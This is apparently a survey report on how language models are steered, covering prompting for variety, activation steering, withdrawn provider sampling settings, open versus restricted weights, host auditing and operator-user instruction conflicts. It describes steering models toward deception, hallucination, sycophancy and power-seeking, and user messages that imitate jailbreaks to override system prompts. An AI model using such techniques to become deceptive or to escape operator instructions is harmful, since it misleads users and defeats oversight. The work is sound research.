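The October 2026 experiment by Dierking and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each end and tested both copies throughout training on questions they hadn't seen. The models were Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and the proprietary GPT-4.1 mini, which outsiders can fine-tune without seeing its weights.

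After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the fine-tuned copies almost always chose the side they had trained on when asked neutral questions. They had started out highly steerable in both directions but became progressively harder to steer to the opposite side. This happened with several training methods and carried over to topics absent from the training data. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, but they lost that ability too with more training.

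A model might fail to follow an instruction because it no longer recognises which action fits, or because it recognises the action and picks the other one anyway. Dierking and colleagues tested recognition separately and found that in most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right action. They then took the fully trained Llama models, whose steerability was close to zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults.

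The retrained Llama models are real examples of model B because they have one-sided defaults but follow instructions. They show that a narrow default doesn't make a model unsteerable, even when the same training caused both. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may partly explain the recovery, but either way the models could follow instructions again.

This experiment measures a different kind of variety from the within-model diversity in the formal-email example. For each question, Dierking and colleagues recorded only which action the model rated more likely. A model that always chose the individualist action on one question and the collectivist action on another would look balanced, even though its answer to each question never varied. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers combine many objectives, so the size of these effects doesn't show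 how much steerability a commercial model has lost.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method that sets how often each perspective should appear by default. In a preliminary test, they used it to train a model towards one side of one value, while moving its mix of views on a second value closer to the chosen mix. They haven't yet tested whether models trained this way stay steerable.

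### Asking for more varied answers

Variety can also be the target of steering. In their response to the claim that language models form a hivemind, Schaeffer and colleagues took the request for a metaphor and reworded it in five ways. The rewordings asked for:

- a creative metaphor
- an original, memorable one without clichés
- one from an unexpected domain
- one by a poet known for startling imagery
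- one that deliberately avoids what most language models would say

They ran every wording on 12 topics with 15 proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

All five rewordings raised the average effective rank of the embeddings. The poet prompt had the largest effect, nearly tripling the effective rank of the pooled replies and raising that of the average model's own replies from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer replies can't explain this, because the poet prompt made replies about 26% shorter.

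It is much less clear that the rewordings produced more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas for only two of them, the poet prompt and the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor, and neither significantly raised the effective number of ideas. The most common idea did become less dominant, falling from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the labeller could classify. But the labeller couldn't classify 39% to 45% of the replies to the reworded prompts, compared with 20% of the originals, and those replies could contain new ideas or just odd phrasing. The study didn't test whether the reworded prompts produced better metaphors.

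These models responded to rewordings that asked for variety, despite their narrow defaults. That doesn't show that a user could get a particular unusual answer, such as a metaphor comparing time to a glacier. Schaeffer and colleagues report averages over the 15 models, which don't show whether the models with more varied defaults changed more, but the replies the researchers collected would be enough to check.

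Verbalized sampling, a prompting method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, asks the model for several metaphors instead of one, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reports a gain in diversity of 1.6 to 2.1 times for creative writing. The method also changes where the variety appears. A model that returns the same five metaphors on every run has no variety between runs, but a user who picks one at random each time can still get five different answers. The model writes the probabilities as text, and they don't necessarily match how often it would give each answer if asked for only one.

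Independent tests have had mixed results. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, using questions with a limited set of correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the set after the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 89.3%. The original prompt was a system prompt, and the plain request wasn't. Moving the plain request into the system prompt cut GPT-4o's coverage to 76.3%, so placement accounts for most of GPT-4o's gap, and asking for probabilities added little.

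*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a project that used language models to write test scenarios for computer-use agents. Verbalized sampling spread over several turns produced more diverse scenarios than separate single requests did. The stronger models gained more from this method, and their output was less varied without it. If variety made models easier to steer, we would expect the models with more varied output to gain more. But the models had their earlier ideas in context only in the multi-turn condition, and this alone could have helped them avoid repetition.

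### Instructions and models on one map

To compare the effect of an instruction with the difference between two models, researchers need to measure both on the same scale. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) do this for 552 open-weight models in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. They calculate the log-probability that each model gives to each response in a fixed set of prompts and responses, rather than collecting replies. This represents every model, and every combination of a model and an altered prompt, as a list of $N$ numbers.

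The distance between two lists has a useful meaning. If $\xi_A$ is model A's list after subtracting its average, then

$$\text{KL}(A,B)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\lVert\xi_A-\xi_B\rVert^2$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 if they are identical. Suppose one model assigns two responses log-probabilities of −10 and −14, and another assigns them −12 and −12. Subtracting each model's average leaves (2, −2) and (0, 0), so the divergence is about 8/4 = 2. If an instruction changes the first model's log-probabilities to −11 and −13, subtracting the average leaves (1, −1), which is halfway to the other model.

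The formula is accurate only when the models are fairly similar. Oyama and colleagues compared its results with estimates from the models' own replies and found a rank correlation of 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 for 24.

The paper also tests two changes to the prompt, adding "Let's think step by step" and repeating the whole prompt. The sum of the two separate shifts predicted the effect of making both changes, with a median relative error of about 6%. If this held for other instructions, someone could test "be formal" and "be brief" separately and predict the effect of asking for both. However, the paper divides the error by the distance between the altered model's position and the average unaltered model. That distance can be much longer than the shift, so the error as a share of the shift may be considerably larger than 6%.

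A researcher could use the map to measure the factor from the email example directly, by choosing pairs of formal and informal replies and calculating how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the formal ones relative to the informal ones. For model B, the increase would be the logarithm of 931, or about 6.8. Nobody has used the map this way. The two prompt changes that Oyama and colleagues tested don't target a particular style or set of values, so the length of a shift shows only that the model moved. Within-model diversity would also need a separate calculation, because it isn't a distance on the map. Like Spectrum Tuning, the method requires exact probabilities, and Oyama and colleagues leave proprietary models to future work.

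### Why the size results can't simply be combined

In the earlier comparisons, larger open-weight models made less varied factual claims, while larger models from the same family were usually easier to steer with prompts. Together, these findings suggest but don't establish that less varied models are easier to steer, because two properties can both be related to size without being related to each other in the way one would expect. If size had a correlation of −0.5 with diversity and 0.5 with steerability, the correlation between diversity and steerability could be anywhere from −1 to 0.5.

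The studies also measured different things in different sets of models. A small model might score high on Wright and colleagues' count of claims because it makes mistakes, and low on Chen and colleagues' Reddit test because it knows little about the community. In that case its lack of knowledge would explain both results, and changing how varied the model is would not make it easier to steer.

### An experiment that would settle it

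One experiment needs to test whether making a model more varied makes it easier to steer, and a separate one needs to test whether a buyer can use a model's variety to predict how easy it is to steer.

To test whether variety makes models easier to steer, a team could take eight base models and turn each into two assistants. Both would train on the same requests, the same number of examples and the same instructions. Only the replies to open-ended requests, which don't specify a style or viewpoint, would differ. One assistant would see the same kind of reply every time, and the other would see many kinds. The team would then steer both towards targets that never appeared in training.

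For each of 100 prompts, the team would sample 20 replies with no instruction, 20 with an instruction to be formal, for example, and 20 with an instruction to be informal. With 16 assistants, that makes 96,000 replies. The team would measure within-model diversity from the replies without an instruction. The steering score is the share of formal replies under the formal instruction minus the share under the informal one. Model A would score zero. Testing both directions keeps a model from scoring badly just because it started close to one of the targets. The team should also check for side effects and count how often each prompt's replies miss the target. If access to variety in training made no difference, all eight pairs would differ in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

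Diversity measured after steering can't be used to predict how well steering works, because successful steering often reduces it. When steering raises a model's share of formal replies from 50% to 98%, for example, its effective number falls from 2 to 1.10. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that stronger steering went with less diversity across a set of replies in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. But *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) found that steering generally increased diversity when models wrote text in less widely used languages without being shown examples.

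Answering the buyer's question would require a survey of released models, including proprietary ones, that accounts for size and release date where they are known. The survey would need at least about 30 models, and with that many, a correlation below roughly 0.36 would be hard to distinguish from zero. To be useful to the buyer, variety would also have to predict steerability better than a direct test that uses the same number of replies. A buyer who can collect 20 replies to a prompt could use all 20 to measure variety, or could collect ten with an instruction and ten without it to see whether the model follows the instruction.

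## Steering with weights, activations and provider settings

Most of the steering described so far used a prompt, which works on any model. Someone with a model's weights can also change how the software samples words, train the model further, or alter its activations while it runs. The provider of a proprietary model decides which of these controls to offer, and several providers have removed some of them from their newest models.

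### What each kind of access allows

The table compares an open-weight model on a user's own computer with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, used through OpenAI's API.

| Means of control | Open-weight model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of reasoning | If the model has such a setting | Yes, but users can't turn it off |
| Temperature and top-p | Any value | Default only |
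| Exact probabilities of words | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Reading or changing activations | Yes | No |

The entries on settings and probabilities come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and the one on fine-tuning from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The controls available can differ between models from the same provider. For example, Dierking and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service.

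The first row covers most everyday steering, and developers publish advice on it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends showing Claude Opus 4.7 examples of suitably concise replies, because these tend to work better than bad examples or a list of things to avoid. It also warns that the model takes instructions more literally than its predecessor. If a user asks for a formal tone in the first of three emails, the model won't assume the other two should be formal as well.

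A model that follows instructions closely will also follow unintended ones. OpenAI reports that Astra follows instructions better than earlier models, but can also be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. An old instruction in a project folder to ask for approval before every change could make the model stop halfway through a job. OpenAI strongly recommends checking such files.

Fine-tuning takes more work than writing a prompt, but its effect lasts, so the instruction doesn't have to be repeated in each request. It isn't always stronger than prompting. In the Reddit community test, fine-tuning on sample answers beat putting sample answers in the prompt for only one of three open-weight models. Fine-tuning can also make a model harder to steer with prompts, as happened with the models that Dierking and colleagues trained towards one side of a dilemma.

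### Settings that providers have withdrawn

Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default, according to Anthropic's documentation. (Top-k limits each draw to the $k$ most likely words.) The same settings can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model sold for fast, high-volume work, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

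OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the option to see word probabilities from their requests unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their users can't change the temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so their users can have either reasoning or a temperature setting, but not both. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many providers, separately reports that OpenAI rejects Astra requests that include a temperature.

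Google accepts the request but ignores the setting, according to its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. This keeps old software running, but it can mislead researchers. A team that samples Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 will get four samples from the same distribution, and may conclude that temperature has no effect on how varied the replies are. How a setting is handled also depends on the service used to reach the model. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, ignores these settings for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error.

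One reason given for leaving the Gemini 3 models at their default settings is that their reasoning works best there. That is plausible, because a reasoning model usually generates its hidden reasoning at the same temperature as its answer. A high temperature meant to produce a more surprising slogan could also introduce mistakes into the reasoning.

### What users lose

Users have lost an easy way to make replies more or less consistent, though Anthropic points out that even a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical replies.

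Suppose a model sorting customer complaints labels one of them "urgent" 80% of the time and "routine" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the model would choose "urgent" 94% of the time. A user who can't change the temperature could instead send the complaint five times and take the majority label, which also gives "urgent" 94% of the time but costs five times as much. The calculation treats the label as a single draw, so it would be less exact for a model that reasons first.

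A majority vote can't replace a higher temperature, because it only makes answers more uniform. Someone who wants more variety has to ask for it in the prompt, and in the tests with metaphors about time, such requests changed the wording more clearly than they added ideas. OpenAI warns that Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and, to counter this, suggests a prompt that bans a list of stock words and constructions.

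Google suggests controlling how predictable the output is with the thinking level and a response schema, which fixes the format of the reply. A schema could force the model to answer either "urgent" or "routine", but it wouldn't by itself let a user set how often the model chooses each one.

Researchers lose more than ordinary users do because they can no longer compare open-weight and proprietary models across a range of temperatures, only at the provider's default.

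Providers have removed other controls as well. Developers could once write the first words of a model's reply and let it continue from there, which was a simple way to set the format or tone. Anthropic's API now rejects this on Opus 4.7 and later, and Google tells developers to remove it from requests to its newer Flash models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that users of that model can't turn off its reasoning or force it to use a tool, such as a search engine. Trhlik and colleagues had Qwen answer without reasoning, a test that nobody outside Anthropic could therefore repeat on Opus 5.5.

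A provider can't withdraw any of these controls from someone who already has a copy of the weights.

### Activation steering step by step

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation steering changes the activations at one or more layers, usually by adding the same list of numbers each time. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used this method to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, writing in capital letters and imitating Marie Curie.

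The first step is to write contrasting examples. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or something neutral. They combined every prompt with 20 questions, giving 200 examples.

The second step is to find a direction. They ran the examples through the model and recorded the activations at layer 15, roughly halfway up the stack. They then averaged the activations for the two kinds of prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

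$$v=\bar{h}^{+}-\bar{h}^{-}$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the examples that call for formality average (4, 1) and the informal ones average (1, 2), the direction $v$ is the difference, (3, −1). If both sets use the same questions, their topics should largely cancel out in the subtraction, leaving mostly the average effect of asking for formality.

The third step is to add the direction while the model writes a new reply. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength:

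$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

With a strength of 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 1.5). The later layers then use the new values. The weights stay the same, so the user can turn the steering on for one request and off for the next.

The last step is to test the result on a wide range of requests. Bas and Novak used 1,000 evaluation prompts per behaviour and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the behaviour, whether they were coherent, and whether they answered the question. They ran GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 and calculated each score from its word probabilities. They couldn't use GPT-6 Astra as a judge in the same way, because it doesn't let users set the temperature or see word probabilities.

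### Choosing the strength

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength rose, the replies showed more of the target behaviour at first, then less. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest strengths. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

The curve probably bends because the addition eventually swamps the original activations. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and the direction has a length of 2. At a strength of 1, the original activation still dominates. At a strength of 20, the addition has a length of 40, four times that of the original, and the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. The model may then be unable to write coherent sentences, including agreeable ones.

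With few examples, the scores peaked at a low steering strength, but with more examples they kept rising to higher strengths. Bas and Novak illustrate this with a single persona, a vegan advocate, so other behaviours may need more or fewer examples.

Developers still have to test which behaviours will respond to steering, because the size of the difference between the two kinds of example did not predict it. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this difference and the steering score was −0.05, even though a larger difference might be expected to give a clearer direction and better results.

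### Activation steering compared with prompting

Bas and Novak also gave the same model a plain instruction, "You are" followed by a description of the persona, and then the question. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed the target under each method.

| Kind of behaviour | Activation steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
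| Familiar types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better on the first two kinds of behaviour and much worse on the other two. Bas and Novak explain this as a difference between disposition and knowledge. A general push in one direction can make a model more outgoing, but to imitate Marie Curie it needs specific facts about her life, which steering seems unable to supply. The averaging may contribute to this, because it keeps what the examples have in common, so a fact relevant to only one of the 20 questions will barely affect the direction.

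The scores don't measure the damage to the rest of the reply. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, Llama and a version of GPT-4. Coherence fell to 49.3 from about 88. Steered models often dropped the user's question and talked about the target behaviour instead. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include steering strengths that no sensible developer would choose. Even so, a lead of two or three points on the target behaviour isn't very useful if the reply no longer answers the question.

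The results for particular kinds of behaviour are less settled than they appear in the table. When the researchers varied the steering strength, pirates and other familiar types had some of the highest peaks and personality traits had lower ones, reversing the order in the table. The comparison with prompting also used a one-line instruction, whereas the steering directions came from five prompts written to bring out each behaviour. Using those five prompts as the baseline would show whether steering adds anything beyond the prompts themselves.

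The largest gains over prompting came on behaviours that developers try to train out of their models. Steering raised the score for hallucination (making up facts) over 60 points more than the instruction did, and it also had large gains on power-seeking and sycophancy. But the average gain across all misaligned behaviours was only about two points, so steering must have done worse than the instruction on some of the others. The 60-point gain could also mean that the model followed the instruction poorly rather than that steering worked unusually well.

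Which method works better also depends on post-training. *Steerable by Design* found that prompts work especially well on heavily post-trained models. Most people use such models, so a good prompt is the sensible first step for them. Activation steering is more useful when an instruction fails or when someone needs to adjust a behaviour by small amounts, since few instructions are as precise as changing the steering strength from 2 to 2.5.

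### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Another study looked for directions for 53 traits in two open-weight models and sorted the traits into three groups. Natural traits already appeared in the models' ordinary replies. Steerable traits were rare or absent at first but became stronger when the researchers added the direction. Intractable traits didn't respond to the standard method.

Both models were helpful and task-oriented by default. All nine traits concerned with acting as an agent were natural. When the models acted as clinicians, their default behaviour on 16 of 17 traits matched what a psychologist independently judged desirable. Steering had its largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which these defaults exclude.

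Part of this pattern probably arises because a trait that is already strong without steering has little room to increase, which is also a problem for Miehling and colleagues' index. But the result shows that a trait can be missing from a model's unsteered replies and still be easy to bring out by steering.

The researchers also combined the 19 general traits in pairs, testing all 171. Adding two steerable traits at once could make the combination collapse, but this never happened when one of the two was a default. A developer who wants a model to be both wildly exaggerated and flattering may therefore find that the two directions fail together even though each works alone.

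Whether a trait is labeled "intractable" depends partly on the method used. For at least one trait, the standard way of finding the steering direction failed, but a different way succeeded. A failed attempt at activation steering is therefore weak evidence that a model can't behave in a certain way.

### Where activation steering goes wrong

An average improvement can hide requests on which steering made the reply worse. Suppose that steering for politeness raises the score by 20 points on 70 requests and lowers it by 10 points on the other 30. The average gain is 11 points, although 30 of the 100 replies became less polite. Bas and Novak cite work from 2024 by Tan and colleagues, who found that many behaviours didn't respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that some, which they called anti-steerable, moved in the opposite direction to the one intended.

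They also found that accidental features of the examples explained a substantial part of the effect on individual requests. For instance, if the agreeable answer in every example is "yes", the direction may partly represent saying "yes". The model would then look more agreeable on a test where "yes" is the agreeable answer and less agreeable on one where it is "no". It helps to balance the examples and to test on ordinary requests that don't resemble them.

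Specific targets tend to be harder to reach than broad ones. On SteerEval, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, control often weakened as targets became more specific, though not when Gemma received a plain instruction. A direction averaged over many examples of autonomy may make a reply sound independent without making the model use the word "self-authored", while an instruction can specify that word.

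Steering can also harm abilities that a test of the target behavior doesn't measure. A developer can easily see the losses of relevance and coherence in the replies, but may miss the loss of safety that *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* warns about. The developer should therefore compare the steered and unsteered models on ordinary knowledge questions, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful, at the steering strength the finished product will use.

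The evidence on activation steering comes mostly from small open-weight models, and more rigorous tests have tended to produce lower estimates of its effect. Bas and Novak cite one re-evaluation of the standard method that found it less effective than earlier work had reported.

### Tracing Llama's clarifying questions

Access to activations can also help explain why a model behaves as it does. In the six-model steering test, Llama 3.3 70B answered 42 of 100 unsteered values-conflict requests with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali looked inside the model for the source of this behavior. The developers of four of the six models withhold the weights, which ruled those models out. Of the other two, only Llama had published weights that matched the version that had produced the replies.

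Jalal-Kamali first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the activations. Before Llama began its reply, the probe predicted whether the model would ask a question, with a cross-validated accuracy of 87%. Always guessing "no" on those 100 requests would give an accuracy of 58%.

A probe shows only that the activations contain information about the coming reply, which the model might not use. To test whether the direction affects the reply, Jalal-Kamali added it to the activations, and the rate of clarifying questions rose from 0% to 86%. Removing the direction cut the natural rate by more than half.

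The effect depends on which way the activations move, not just how far. Jalal-Kamali checked whether any change of the same size would disrupt the model enough to make it ask what the user meant, but a random direction of the same length changed nothing. Repeating the removal on a separate set of requests had an even stronger effect. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to zero.

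The random direction is a fairly easy control to pass, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents. A harder test would add a direction of the same length for another behaviour, such as formality. If adding it also produced clarifying questions, the effect would be less specific than it looks. The clarifying-question direction might also represent something broader, such as the model's estimate that a request is missing information. Since removing it didn't eliminate the questions, other parts of the model probably contribute too.

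A user who wants more clarifying questions could probably get them by asking the model for them, so the experiment's value is in explaining why Llama asks them. Jalal-Kamali could count how often Llama asked questions from its replies alone, but needed the weights to test a cause. Only Anthropic can run such a test on Claude Opus 4.7, which asked for clarification even more often than Llama.

### Authorised and unauthorised control

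Anyone who has the weights can use the same techniques, so the techniques can increase both kinds of steerability that Hoscilowicz distinguishes, authorised (by builders and users) and unauthorised (by attackers). For example, a direction that helps a researcher detect deception could also help a fraudster make a model more deceptive. Misaligned behaviours were among the easiest to steer towards, which Bas and Novak regard as a potential risk.

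Open weights give people control over their own copies of a model. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers and lets patients send only prompts, a patient can't change the activations of the hospital's copy. But outsiders can alter their own copies and search them for weaknesses that the hospital's copy may share.

Whether a change is authorised also depends on who has the right to permit it. Suppose a clinic trains an open-weight model to discuss drug doses frankly with its doctors, although the developer trained the model to avoid the subject. The clinic has authorised the change, but the developer hasn't. A licence can forbid such changes but can't physically prevent them.

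#### The case for open access

Access to a model's weights lets outsiders find out why it behaves as it does. Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the comparison of base and tuned models in *Spectrum Tuning*, and the study of 53 traits all depended on having them. If a developer says a proprietary model has no hidden tendency to deceive, outsiders can test its replies, but they can't look for the tendency in its activations.

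Open weights also protect users from a provider's decisions. A company that had built its product around a low temperature had to redesign the product to move to Opus 4.7. With a downloaded model, it could have kept the setting. People can also adapt a downloaded model for purposes its developer never served, as the makers of the 14 medical models in the robot test did. They can do this without sending private records to another company.

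There is also a political argument. If only a few companies can change models at a deep level, those companies decide which values and viewpoints everyone else's assistants express by default. Users can ask for different ones, but training can make a model worse at answering such requests, as it did in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues. Users of a closed model then depend on its provider to repair it.

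#### The case for restricted access

A provider can run a hosted model with protections that don't depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic runs separate classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 to detect dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment. Since October 2026, resellers of Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which customer a request is for, so Anthropic can ban one customer without cutting off the reseller. These protections work because every request passes through the provider. People who run a downloaded model decide whether to add them.

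Providers can also give different people different levels of access. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and offered the same capabilities as Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had verified, for example for cybersecurity work. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can change or withdraw it, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

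Even if thousands of people use an open-weight model responsibly, a single attacker may use it to do serious damage to people who had no part in the decision to release it. For the most capable models, it is reasonable to want evidence of safety before releasing the weights, because the release cannot be reversed.

#### Where the disagreement lies

The protections on hosted models can also block legitimate work. Anthropic tells people who test computer systems for security flaws to apply to a verification programme, because its safeguards may otherwise refuse their requests. In September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for early refusals in three categories where it measures few false positives, but kept them free in other categories. This suggests that its safeguards refuse more harmless requests in those other categories. Hosting also doesn't prevent all misuse, since people can still attack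 a proprietary model through prompts.

Restricting the best models may only delay the spread of a capability. If open-weight models trail them by four to seven months, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, keeping one company's weights private delays the spread by about that long, unless developers of open-weight models also hold back. A few months could be enough to repair vulnerable software, but not to retrain a workforce or rewrite a country's laws.

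The danger of releasing a model's weights therefore depends largely on what the model can do. Open weights for a small model that drafts emails add little danger, because anyone who wants to write a deceptive email has other ways to do it. Unauthorised control of a model that could carry out a major cyberattack with little help would be far more serious, so the case for restricting access to it is stronger. People who agree on this can still disagree about how close current models are to that capability, or about how much an attacker would gain over the tools already available.

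*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access between fully open and fully closed. For example, a provider could let approved researchers read and alter a model's activations on the provider's servers while it logs their activity. The researchers could then repeat the Llama experiment on a proprietary model. They would still need the provider's permission for each project, and the provider could end their access if it disliked the results.

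## Checking a deployed system and its replacements

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant on an open-weight model. The shop is the operator, the business that deploys the model and writes its system prompt. It rents the model from a commercial host, and the model's developer releases a new version every few months. The assistant's behaviour can change when the host alters how it runs the weights, when the shop edits the system prompt, when a customer contradicts that prompt, or when a new version replaces the old one. An assistant that passes the shop's tests in March may therefore behave differently in June.

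### The same weights on different hosts

A host may store a model's weights at lower precision, called quantization, to make the model cheaper to run, but this slightly changes its output probabilities. The host may also add a watermark to the text or make a mistake in the sampling settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes from replies alone.

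The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to both the host and a trusted copy of the weights, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of replies. The kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same character, so "river" and "rivet" match in four of five. To check whether chance could explain the discrepancy, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a discrepancy as large as the original, the host is probably serving a different distribution.

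This kernel is crude, since "River" and "a river" don't match in any position although they mean the same thing. The test still works because the crudeness affects comparisons within each set as much as those between the sets. In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, so a host could pass despite a real change.

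In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (each a particular model on a particular host), covering four Llama models and nine hosts. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Four of these were Perplexity's and three were Amazon's, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, but the researchers say they didn't share the results with any of the hosts before publication.

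Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and its sample replies looked less varied. A researcher who used Llama through Perplexity could have concluded that the open-weight model itself lacked variety.

More endpoints failed on coding and general instructions than on continuing Wikipedia paragraphs, so the shop should test a host with its own customers' questions. A failed test shows that the replies differ, but not that they are worse. On coding problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

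These results are two years old, and the hosts may have changed since, so 11 in 31 is not a current failure rate. A more recent study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), applied the same test to three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. On competition maths and science questions, one service's "GPT-4o mini" and "GPT-5" gave replies statistically distinguishable from those of the official models. Buyers of proprietary models can therefore have the same problem if they don't buy from an official source. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful.

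The shop can use the same method to detect later changes by comparing new replies with those it saved when it approved the model. For a proprietary model, saved replies are the only reference available. Even a narrow update can have broad effects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on code for just 42 steps, and more than half the time their test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

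### When the operator and the user disagree

Suppose the shop's system prompt tells the assistant to reply in JSON, a structured format that the website can read, but a customer asks for plain prose. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 conflicts of this kind. A program could check which instruction each reply followed.

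When the system prompt and the user did not conflict, every model followed instructions from either one at least 94% of the time. When they did conflict, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. If the shop tested only ordinary requests, it would give nearly the same score to models that behave in opposite ways when a customer objects.

The researchers also put both conflicting instructions in the user's message to measure how much authority the system prompt adds. The table shows how much more often the models followed an instruction when it was in the system prompt.

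| Model | Effect of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 points |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 points |

Gemma 3 27B has no separate place for a system prompt, so its software adds that text to the user's message. This is probably why the system prompt has so little effect. If a shop switched from this model to Gemma 4 31B, the same system prompt would have a much larger effect.

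Rewriting the system prompt helps with some models but not others. More authoritative wording raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's message imitated a jailbreak, the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore fail on its replacement.

Llama 3.1 8B favors the user, but its activations still contain information about the conflict. A probe on them predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the type of conflict and the wording alone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a direction to the activations, which raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% among the coherent replies on four conflicts. An operator with access to the weights could try this, though it made little difference on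 some of the conflicts.

All 41 conflicts concern format, wording, style or required content, and the study includes no proprietary models. It doesn't show whether a model that ignores a request for JSON would also ignore a limit on refunds.

### Stress-testing a developer's rules

Developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document describing how its models should behave, and trains them to follow it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such rules settle difficult cases.

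The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each of 150,000 random pairs, they had a model write a request that set the two values against each other, then two more versions that leaned towards one value or the other. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third. After they removed refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, including a diverse subset of 300,000.

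Twelve proprietary models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models did on more than 70,000. High disagreement again means a standard deviation of at least 1.5 on the 0–6 value scale. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict, so these counts don't show how often the models would disagree about ordinary customer questions.

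Next, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the five OpenAI models' replies complied with the Model Spec. A reply failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests from each of three groups.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
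|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

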